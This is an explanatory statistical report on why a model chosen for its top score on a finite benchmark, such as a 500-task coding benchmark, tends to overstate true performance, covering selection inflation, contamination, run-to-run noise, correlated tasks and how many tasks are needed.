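# Optimising a model against a finite sample of evaluation tasks: why the sampled score and true performance diverge

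## The setting: a sample of tasks and the distribution behind it

AI developers and outside evaluators measure a model's performance by averaging its results on a set of tasks. The set is finite and usually small compared with the range of work people will later give the model. A benchmark (a fixed, shared set of tasks) may contain a few hundred programming problems, while programmers will bring the model millions. The average on those few hundred is an estimate of how well the model would do on the rest, and it can be too high or too low. The estimate becomes less trustworthy when a developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, because that score tends to overstate how well the chosen version will do on other tasks.

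This report refers throughout to a developer, who builds models and picks among them, and an evaluator, who wants to know how the chosen model performs across all the tasks that matter. The evaluator may be a regulator, a customer or the developer's own safety team. Their interests can differ. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluations as advertisements as much as scorecards, because developers need to satisfy investors and win customers. It also shows that choices made after training can change a score substantially. Mixtral-8x7B got 56.7% on the multiple-choice benchmark ARC Challenge with one common style of prompt and 81.3% with another. A *candidate* is therefore any model, checkpoint (a saved state from partway through training), prompt or configuration that the developer chooses among.

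The running example is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, the model must repair a fault in a real program, and automated tests check whether the repair works. The model scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Some benchmarks also give fractions, but all scores here lie between 0 and 1. The benchmark's builders drew the 500 tasks at random from a much larger population, say every fault report of a certain kind on a code-hosting site. The *task distribution* is that population together with the probability of drawing each task. The *sampled score* is the model's average score over the 500 tasks.

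*True performance* is the model's expected score over the evaluator's task distribution, meaning the tasks the evaluator wants the model to do well on, weighted by how much each matters. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, defines the evaluator's utility this way, as the average of the model's performance across tasks, weighted by each task's social relevance, for instance the probability that people in general encounter it. Nobody can compute this average directly, because nobody has the full list of tasks.

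The example takes its size and scores from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot in which 173 models had scores and two tied for the lead at 79.2%. The real benchmark's tasks are not a plain random draw, because they are a human-validated subset of an older collection (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI, which published it, calls it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The example leaves out these defects because the difficulty it illustrates would remain without them.

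### A model fixed before the draw

Suppose the developer finishes a model before the 500 tasks are drawn and doesn't change it afterwards. Let D be the distribution the tasks come from, and p the model's average score over all of D. Each task is a random draw from D, so the model's expected score on it is p. The sampled score is the average of the 500 scores, so its expected value is also p. Any one sample may give a score that is too high or too low, but the errors average out over many samples. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. This argument requires that the model not depend on which tasks were drawn, which is no longer true when the model is selected by its score on them.

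How far a single sample is likely to miss is a matter of variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The *task variance* is the variance of the model's score from task to task. If the draws are independent, the variance of the sampled score is the task variance divided by the number of tasks, n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of a miss. A pass/fail score equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

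p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For a model with 79% accuracy on 500 tasks this gives

standard error = √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this figure beside every score, with the observed score standing in for the unknown p. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Here it runs from about 75.4% to 82.6%, which is a wide band in a field where the leaders are often less than a point apart.

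The calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a population and that they are independent. Miller calls this population a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", and most benchmark builders never sampled from one. Many benchmarks also contain related tasks, such as several questions about the same passage, and a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. When Miller accounted for these clusters on the reading benchmark DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Results on coding tasks from only 12 projects could be correlated in the same way, in which case 1.8 points is too small.

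### Finite-sample error and distribution mismatch

So far the tasks have come from the distribution that the evaluator cares about. Often they do not. The 500 tasks may all concern Python, while the evaluator wants to know how the model handles software in any language. The gap between the sampled score and true performance then has two parts:

sampled score − true performance
= (a) [sampled score − performance on D]
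+ (b) [performance on D − performance on the evaluator's distribution].

This identity subtracts performance on D and adds it back, so it holds for every model, however the developer arrived at it. Part (a) is finite-sample error, and part (b) is distribution mismatch. If a model scores 79% on the 500 tasks but would score 77% over all of D and 70% over the evaluator's distribution, the nine-point gap consists of two points of finite-sample error and seven of mismatch. Drawing 5,000 tasks from D instead of 500 would cut the standard error from 1.8 points to about 0.6, but it would not reduce the mismatch.

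The decomposition adapts one that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues used in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks and split the difference between a model's error on the old and new test sets into three terms. Their adaptivity gap corresponds to part (a), and their distribution gap to part (b). The third term, the generalization gap, arises only because the new test set was a finite sample. With 10,000 new images for ImageNet, it was at most about one percentage point in either direction, and it disappears when a whole distribution replaces the new test set.

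Recht and colleagues point out that for a model independent of the test set, part (a) is ordinary sampling error, as likely to raise the model's score as to lower it. Tuning on the test set removes that symmetry, and keeping the top scorer raises part (a) on average.

The two parts are hard to tell apart from scores alone. If a model scores nine points lower on a new set of tasks, luck may have raised its score on the old set, or the new tasks may be harder. Recht and colleagues say that a clean test would have been possible if the original builders had collected a larger pool, split it at random and kept one half hidden for several years. The researchers knew of no such half for either benchmark. Tasks from the same distribution that were not used to choose the candidate are called *held-out tasks*. The score on them is an unbiased estimate of performance on D, and subtracting it from the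 original score isolates part (a), apart from the held-out set's sampling error. Measuring part (b) requires tasks from the evaluator's own distribution.

### Selection, and three things easily confused with it

Selection on a sample happens when a developer scores several candidates on the same tasks and keeps one because of its score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that a reported score might be used to answer: which candidate looked best on the tasks used in the search, and how well the candidate that the search returns will do, on average, on fresh tasks. These questions differ only when there is a search, because otherwise the developer settled on the system before seeing any results.

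A sampled score can overstate true performance without any misconduct or defect in the benchmark. Suppose twenty prompts for one model are tested on the same 500 tasks, none of which were in the model's training data. Each prompt's score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate of its true performance. The highest of the twenty scores still tends to be too high, because a prompt can rank first partly by happening to suit these particular tasks.

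*Contamination* means that test tasks were in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a single model and compares it with no others, but the training text includes the 500 tasks with their solutions. The score can then be far above performance on D, even though there was no selection among models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, with copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in the training data. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

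Contamination and selection both belong to part (a) of the decomposition, and Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. They need different remedies, though, because deleting the 500 tasks from the training data fixes contamination but not selection. Held-out tasks reveal either problem but don't show which one it is. The Thai legal benchmark *NitiBench+* (2026) has a public and a hidden split, and 13 models' scores differ between them by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. *NitiBench+* treats a public score far above the hidden one as a sign that a model has seen the public split. That is reasonable, though a developer who tried hundreds of prompts on the public split could produce the same gap.

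*Training aimed at a known type of task* can raise the score without using any tasks from the benchmark. A developer who knows that the benchmark consists of Python repairs might train on 50,000 others and raise the score from 70% to 79%. If the model also scores about 79% on 500 new tasks drawn from D, the gain over D is real and part (a) has not grown. The same model may have gained nothing on Java, in which case the training has widened part (b). Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this practice, unlike training on test data, is not malpractice. It does distort comparisons, however. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, newer models seem to make better use of computing power than older ones, but according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the three work, old and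 new models follow the same scaling law after an adjustment for training on the test task.

Contamination is not always clearly distinct from this kind of training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "task contamination" for an intermediate case, in which a model's pretraining data includes a benchmark's training examples but not its test items. A model trained on 10,000 near-identical arithmetic problems may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. An experiment in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows how to distinguish the cases. The researchers split a benchmark in half, trained a model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. A gain only on the duplicated half suggests that the model learned particular items. A gain on both halves but not on the related benchmark suggests that it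 learned the type of task, which the paper calls shallow generalization.

*Run-to-run randomness* is the easiest of the three to check, because it only requires running the same model on the same 500 tasks again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) and temperature (the setting that governs randomness in its output). The highest and lowest scores in each set of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

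Averaging over more runs reduces this randomness, but the average converges to the model's expected score on those 500 tasks, not on the population. Wang (2025) illustrates this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A answers 50 correctly and model B 52. Even if both models were deterministic, so that a rerun changed nothing, the number correct would vary with a standard deviation of 5 from one draw of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of two questions is weak evidence that B is better.

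With one attempt per task, p(1 − p) is the sum of the variation between tasks and the variation between attempts at the same task, so the 1.8 points cover both. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough split. One of their agents averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points for that accuracy, which suggests that variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter of the total variance. The rest comes from which tasks were sampled, and rerunning the same tasks would never reveal it.

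### Why hiding the tasks is not enough

Keeping the 500 tasks secret and reporting only scores protects against contamination for as long as the tasks stay secret. It does not prevent selection, because the developer needs only the scores to select.

Suppose a candidate passes 390 of the 500 hidden tasks, or 78%. The developer changes the prompt and submits again, and the new version passes 395. The developer keeps the change, knowing that it suits this sample despite having seen none of the tasks. Some of the five-task gain may hold across D and some may be luck, but the score doesn't show how much is each. A score on 500 pass/fail tasks can take 501 values, so each submission can reveal up to about nine bits of information about the sample. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of the same holdout as one way the evaluation signal can reach a model while bypassing the data entirely.

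*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants see the test questions but not the answers. An entrant who changes one yes-or-no answer and gets an exact score back can tell from the change in score whether the new answer is right. Blum and Hardt observe that once entrants use this feedback in their next submission, the score on the hidden answers is no longer an unbiased estimate of true performance. The competition platform Kaggle limits how often teams may resubmit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores it releases. It also computes the final ranking on a separate private portion of the test set, which makes that ranking more reliable, but scores on the public leaderboard can still be inflated.

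Even a single round of comparison introduces some bias. Xu and colleagues note that this bias persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise, not from access to the tasks. Repeated comparisons add to it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

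## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, each with a true performance of 50%. The developer scores them all on 100 pass/fail tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume for now that the candidates' results are independent of one another. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of the scores will fall between 45% and 55%. A few will be further from 50%, and the developer keeps the candidate whose score is furthest above it.

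The highest score is at most some value v only if all 20 scores are at most v. If F(v) is the probability that a single candidate scores at most v, the probability for the highest of 20 independent scores is F(v)²⁰. With 100 tasks, each score roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. One candidate has an even chance of scoring below 50%, but the chance that all 20 do so is about one in a million. The average of the highest score follows from the same distribution. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is about 1.87 on average, so the winner's average score is

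50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59.3%.

Every candidate, including the winner, has a true performance of 50%, so the winner's score is inflated by 9.3 points even without cheating. On 100 new tasks, the winner would average 50%.

The lowest of the 20 scores averages 40.7%, as far below the true score as the winner's is above it, and the average of all 20 is still correct. Among equally good models, those near the top of a ranking tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones, a pattern Xu and colleagues call rank-induced bias.

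### How inflation grows with the number of candidates

When K candidates are each scored on n tasks and the task variance is σ², each score has standard error s = σ/√n. The candidates' errors (sampled score minus true performance) are e₁, …, e_K, and M is the largest of them. If the candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error wins, so the expected inflation is E[M], the average of M.

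A short argument shows how large this can be. For a normal error with mean zero and standard error s, the average of exp(te) is exp(t²s²/2) for any number t. Then for any positive t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ E[exp(te₁)] + … + E[exp(te_K)] = K exp(t²s²/2).

The left-hand inequality is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential curve bends upwards. The next one holds because exp(tM) is one of the K terms in the sum and the others are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

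E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + ts²/2.

This is true for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 ln K)/s. The result is

expected inflation ≤ s√(2 ln K) = σ√(2 ln K / n).

For 20 candidates and 100 tasks, the bound is 12.2 points and the actual inflation is 9.3. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of candidates in the same example.

| Equal, independent candidates | Average largest error, in standard errors | Inflation on 100 tasks, in points | Upper bound, in points |
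|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 18.6 |

Choosing the best of ten candidates inflates the score almost half as much as choosing the best of a thousand, because the bound on this inflation grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K, the number of candidates. Squaring the number of candidates, from 20 to 400, raises the bound by a factor of √2. The number of tasks has a stronger effect, since quadrupling it halves the bound.

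The derivation never used independence, so the bound also covers candidates whose errors are related. It covers candidates with unequal true performance too, because the winner's error can't exceed M even if another candidate has the largest error. If the candidates' standard errors differ, s should be the largest of them. The normal approximation isn't needed either, since Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound for any scores between 0 and 1, with σ replaced by its largest possible value, 1/2. A pass/fail task with a 50% success rate has exactly that σ, so the 12.2-point limit holds without the approximation.

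### Candidates that pass and fail the same tasks

Twenty prompts for one model will mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If a sample happens to contain many easy tasks, all 20 scores go up together, which doesn't help any one prompt beat the rest.

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler describe the same effect in oil exploration, in an example reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). An oil company that compares several ways to develop one field may use the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground for all of them. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount. In a simpler case, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the higher of the two overstates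 the truth on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so there is no overstatement on average.

For equal candidates with normal errors the reduction has a simple formula. Suppose any two of them have correlation r, a number that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. Each error can then be written as a shared part plus a private part:

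eᵢ = s(√r · Z₀ + √(1 − r) · Zᵢ),

where Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_K are independent standard normal draws. The variance of eᵢ is s²(r + 1 − r) = s², as it should be, and two candidates have only Z₀ in common, which gives the correlation r. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on who wins, and it averages to zero. The developer selects only on the private part. Expected inflation is therefore

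√(1 − r) × (inflation for independent candidates).

With r = 0.75 the factor is one half, and the winner of the 20 averages about 54.7% instead of 59.3%. Two candidates with this correlation that each pass half the tasks get the same result on 87.5% of all tasks, whereas independent candidates would agree on only half. Even when the candidates are this similar, choosing the best of 20 inflates the score by 4.7 points.

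Real candidates differ in ability, and some pairs have more strongly correlated scores than others. Ten prompts for one model and ten for another, for example, would have high correlations within each group and lower ones between the groups. If all 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark in the running example, had a true success rate of 79% and their measured scores were independent, the leader's score would be inflated by about 4.9 points. Xu and colleagues, whose method allows any pattern of correlation between models, estimate an inflation of 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. Their estimate is lower because most of the 173 models were too far behind to win by luck, and the models near the top presumably solve many of the same tasks.

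Even 0.9 points is a lot on that leaderboard, where the top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points.

### Inflation and regret

An inflated score and a bad choice are different problems. Score inflation is how far the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true performance, while regret is how much true performance the developer lost by not choosing the best candidate. In the example with 20 equal candidates, inflation is 9.3 points, but regret is zero because no candidate was better than the one chosen.

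The reverse cannot happen: expected regret is never larger than expected inflation. To see why, call the chosen candidate c and the truly best one b, and write S for a sampled score and P for true performance. The chosen candidate's error can be split up as

S_c − P_c = (S_c − S_b) + (S_b − P_b) + (P_b − P_c).

The bracket S_c − S_b is the winner's lead over the best candidate on the sample. It is zero or positive, because the developer chose c for having the top score. The bracket S_b − P_b is the best candidate's own sampling error. Which candidate is truly best doesn't depend on the sample, so this error averages to zero, as it does for any model fixed before the draw. The remaining bracket, P_b − P_c, is the regret. Averaging over all possible samples gives

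expected inflation = expected regret + average lead of the winner over the best candidate.

The lead is never negative, so inflation is at least as large as regret. The proof slightly extends Ben-Haim's proof of Smith and Winkler's theorem that expected inflation is never negative. (His notes call inflation "regret".) The proof requires every candidate's score to be unbiased before selection. If some candidates had trained on the test tasks, S_b − P_b might not average to zero and the inequality could fail.

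Any upper bound on inflation is also an upper bound on regret, so σ√(2 ln K / n) bounds both. If a developer tests 20 candidates on 100 tasks, the expected loss from choosing the wrong one is at most 12.2 points, however the candidates' abilities are spread. Inflation can still be large when regret is small.

Now take a case in which both are present. Two candidates have true performances of 50% and 55%, and the developer scores them on 100 tasks, again with independent results. Their standard errors are 5.00 and 4.97 points, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

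√(5.00² + 4.97²) ≈ 7.05 points.

The better candidate leads by 5 points on average, which is 5/7.05 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations. A normal variable falls more than 0.71 standard deviations below its mean about 24% of the time, so the worse candidate scores higher in about 24% of samples. Picking it loses 5 points, so expected regret is 0.24 × 5 ≈ 1.2 points.

Inflation is the winner's average score minus its average true performance. The higher of the two scores averages 56.0%. The winner's true performance is 55% in 76% of samples and 50% in the other 24%, for an average of 53.8%. Inflation is therefore about 2.2 points. By the identity above, this is the sum of 1.2 points of regret and 1.0 point from the winner's average lead in score over the better candidate, counting the lead as zero when the better candidate wins.

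The table repeats the calculation with the weaker candidate fixed at 50%.

| Better candidate's true performance | Chance that the worse one wins | Expected regret, in points | Expected inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (equal) | 0 | 2.8 |
| 55% | 24% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.04 |

As the gap in true performance between the candidates widens, inflation falls steadily, but regret rises and then falls. Choosing the worse candidate is a common mistake when the two are almost equal, but it loses little performance. The loss from a mistake grows with the gap, but mistakes become rarer, and they hardly ever happen when the candidates are far apart. For two candidates tested on 100 tasks, regret is close to its highest when the gap is about 5 points.

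Smith and Winkler ran a similar calculation for three options with evenly spaced true values, but the inflation figures they first published were wrong. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they trace the mistake to their simulation and give new values. With the options one standard error apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and inflation is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 first published. For candidates with true performances of 45%, 50% and 55% and standard errors of 5 points, that is about 2.7 points. With the options two standard errors apart, inflation is 0.21 standard errors instead of 0.05. Inflation shrinks as the options separate, as the original paper claimed, but much more slowly than in its figures. The old numbers still appear in later work, for instance in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

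### From oil auctions to decision analysis

Economists met this effect in auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits its discovery to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land, where the oil is worth about the same to all of them. Nobody knows how much oil there is, so each company relies on its own experts. If the experts' estimates are correct on average but vary widely, the company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most and therefore win.

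*On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper, models the engineers' hypothesis mathematically. It quotes their conclusion that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. Even if the company's estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, they will be too high on the ones it wins. The model supports the hypothesis and extends it beyond oil leases.

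The engineers were trying to explain why oil companies had found plenty of oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico but had earned less on their investments there since 1950 than a local credit union would have paid them. Whether the companies lost money outright depends on the accounting. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen analysed 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used other assumptions about prices and discount rates and found that the companies made a profit on the same sales, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had bid less. That fits the engineers' explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

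Laboratory evidence is cleaner because the true value is known. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Selecting the highest bidder more than offset the students' tendency to guess too low.

The number of bidders matters too, as the number of candidates does. Capen and his colleagues asked how the winner of a tract should feel "if he won against 50 others." In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted for rational bidders. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where the theory predicted a profit of $4.68. The larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have been more cautious.

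*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) applies the idea to a single decision maker, rather than rival bidders, who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the decision maker should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased, because the selection itself causes the disappointment. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse and argued that people in their field underappreciated it. For a developer choosing among 20 candidates, the estimates are the sampled scores and the expected disappointment is score inflation.

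The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse both involve the largest of several noisy estimates. In the oil auction, many companies each estimate the value of one tract and see only their own estimate. In the optimizer's curse, one person estimates the values of many options and sees all the estimates. The auction has only one tract, so the winner's risk is paying too much for it. A developer doesn't pay more for a candidate with a higher score, but the candidates can differ in true performance, so the developer can end up with a worse one.

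Thaler describes an auction winner as cursed if they either lose money or make a smaller profit than expected. Only the second case applies to choosing a model, since the chosen model can perform worse than its score suggested.

The remedies also differ. A bidder has to lower the bid to allow for having overestimated the value, but not so much that a rival gets the tract. Both concerns grow with the number of rivals. Thaler remarks that solving for the best bid "is not trivial", and that the curse would not occur if all bidders were fully rational. A developer choosing among its own candidates has no rivals to outguess. Smith and Winkler recommend that the decision maker first combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement formed beforehand about how good the options are likely to be, and then choose. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that it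 is often unclear where the prior should come from.

Xu and colleagues use the phrase "winner's curse" for AI leaderboards. But a customer who picks the top model from a leaderboard is more like Smith and Winkler's decision maker, because the customer can see every model's score and the models differ.

### When inflation does no harm

A developer might reply that an error in the score doesn't matter as long as the right candidate wins, because the score was only used to choose between candidates.

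The top score is a sensible guide if the developer uses the scores only to choose among the candidates, and the candidates all took the same tasks and have about the same standard error. Correcting the scores for luck would usually not change the choice. Suppose the developer thinks beforehand that the candidates' true performances lie around 50%, and pulls every score halfway towards that figure. A score of 60% becomes 55% and a score of 56% becomes 53%, but the ranking stays the same. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the same observation and concludes that the main benefit of the correction is a more realistic expectation of the result.

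The objection fails when the standard errors differ. Another commenter in that discussion imagines ten boxes of coins. One is correctly labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels contain random errors, and the highest of these is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

A developer could easily end up in the same situation. Suppose it tests nine experimental candidates on only 25 tasks each to save money, and has tested an established candidate on 2,500. The true performance of each experimental candidate is 45%, and that of the established one is 50%. The standard errors are about 10 points for the experimental candidates and 1 point for the established one. If the results are independent, the highest of the nine experimental scores averages about 60%, and it beats the established candidate's score more than nine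 times in ten. The developer loses almost 5 points of true performance on average by choosing the top scorer. Shrinking the scores towards a prior would prevent many of these mistakes, because the noisy scores would move much further than the precise one.

An inflated score also does harm when someone compares it with a fixed standard. An evaluator might approve a model for some use only if it passes at least 60 of 100 tasks. A single candidate with a true performance of 50% has a 2.8% chance of passing that many. If the developer tests 20 such candidates and submits the best score, the chance is about 44%. The developer's choice of candidate is not a mistake, since all 20 are equally good, but whenever the best score reaches 60, the evaluator approves a model whose true performance is 10 points below the standard.

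A similar problem arises when a customer compares developers who have tested different numbers of candidates. Suppose one developer submits the best-scoring of 20 independent candidates, each with a true performance of 50%, and another submits a single candidate with a true performance of 55%. On 100 tasks, the first developer's model scores 59.3% on average and beats the second's about 78% of the time. Neither developer had a better candidate to submit, so the inflated score did no harm within the first company. But a customer who buys the higher-scoring model loses an average of 3.9 points of true performance compared with buying the better model, because the inflation often puts the weaker one ahead.

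Smith and Winkler also suggest that decision makers who repeatedly see results fall short of the analysis may become sceptical of analysis in general. An evaluator who has learned to expect a drop of several points may start to discount every developer's score by that amount, even when the developer tested only one model and reported its score.

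## How many tasks are enough

The inflation of a winning score is proportional to the standard error of the candidates' scores. A developer can reduce that error by adding new tasks or by rerunning the same tasks and averaging the results, but rerunning removes only part of it.

### More runs or more tasks

Suppose a model passes task i with probability qᵢ. Its sampled score varies both with the tasks drawn and from run to run. Let B, the between-task variance, be the variance of qᵢ over the task distribution, and let W, the run variance, be the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). If the developer runs each of n tasks R times and averages everything,

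variance of the sampled score = (B + W/R) / n.

With a single run per task, B + W equals p(1 − p), the pass/fail variance in the earlier calculations. Running each task more times reduces only W/R, while adding tasks reduces the contribution of both terms to the score's variance.

Miller works through a case in which the qᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

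| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

With 400 runs available, running 400 different tasks once each gives a smaller error than running 100 tasks four times each, or even any number of times. Repeats can still be worthwhile when new tasks are hard to write, but once W/R is well below B, more repeats barely reduce the error. Mistral-7B has nearly the same accuracy on ARC Challenge and MMLU, but Biderman and colleagues give it a margin of error of about 2.9 points on ARC Challenge and 0.8 points on MMLU, because MMLU has roughly twelve times as many questions.

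Repeated runs would add little precision to the score of the SWE-bench Verified agent discussed earlier, which averaged 63.5%. Ten runs would lower the score's standard error only from about 2.2 points to 1.9, and no number of runs on the same tasks would bring it below about 1.85.

Researchers sometimes report only the randomness between runs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 answers per problem. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the paper treats differences of a point or less as noise. This is reasonable for those 30 problems, but if their difficulty were spread as in Miller's example, the choice of problems would by itself contribute a standard error of about 5.3 points to each score.

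Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every task becomes a certain pass or a certain failure. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and reruns can no longer reduce the variance. Wang found a similar shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the variance came from run randomness at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between tasks at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

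How much reruns reduce the inflation in the winner's score depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose 20 equally good candidates are tested on 100 tasks, again with Miller's spread of difficulty. If each candidate has its own pattern of easy and hard tasks, unrelated to the others', unlimited reruns cut the winner's inflation from 9.3 points to 5.4. The remaining inflation arises because the winner is the candidate that the sampled tasks happened to suit best. If all 20 candidates have the same chance of success as each other on any given task, they differ only in the luck of their runs, and enough reruns remove the inflation entirely.

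When two candidates are nearly identical, most of the noise in their score difference comes from variation between repeated evaluation runs rather than between tasks. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and measured both on SWE-bench Verified. The between-task standard error of the score difference was only about a sixth of the run standard error. Averaging over repeated evaluation runs therefore helps a lot when a developer compares neighbouring checkpoints. It helps less with models from different families, because they are more likely to fail on different tasks.

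The same split gives the number of tasks needed to tell two candidates apart. Let ω² be the variance, from task to task, of the difference between their chances of success, and let W₁ and W₂ be their run variances. To detect a true difference of d with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time, Miller's formula requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + W₁/R + W₂/R) / d².

With ω² = 1/9 and no run variance, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 tasks. With 198 tasks and W₁ = W₂ = 1/6, increasing the runs per task from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

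### Tasks that are not independent draws

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If a benchmark's n tasks come in groups of m, and two tasks from the same group have correlation ρ, each task adds its own variance σ² to the total and a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its group. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The sample is worth only as much as an independent sample of

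effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When scores on tasks in the same group have correlation ρ, the effective number of tasks falls from the full count at ρ = 0 to the number of groups at ρ = 1. In Miller's figures for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error is 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 if all the questions were independent. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give the same precision as about 700 independent ones.

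Variants made from a single template can be much more alike. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its school mathematics templates into many problems. For the small mathematics model he used, ρ was 0.74, which makes 100 problems from 10 templates equivalent to 13 independent ones under the formula. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points for these samples and 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

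Qiu warns that automated pipelines that score many candidates on small subsets could treat noise as real differences of 10 points or more. The risk is greatest when the candidates are scored on different subsets, because on a shared subset some of the effect of the templates' difficulty cancels out.

With J groups, adding more tasks to each group cannot raise the effective sample size above J/ρ. For example, tasks from ten templates with a ρ of 0.74 are equivalent to at most 13.5 independent problems.

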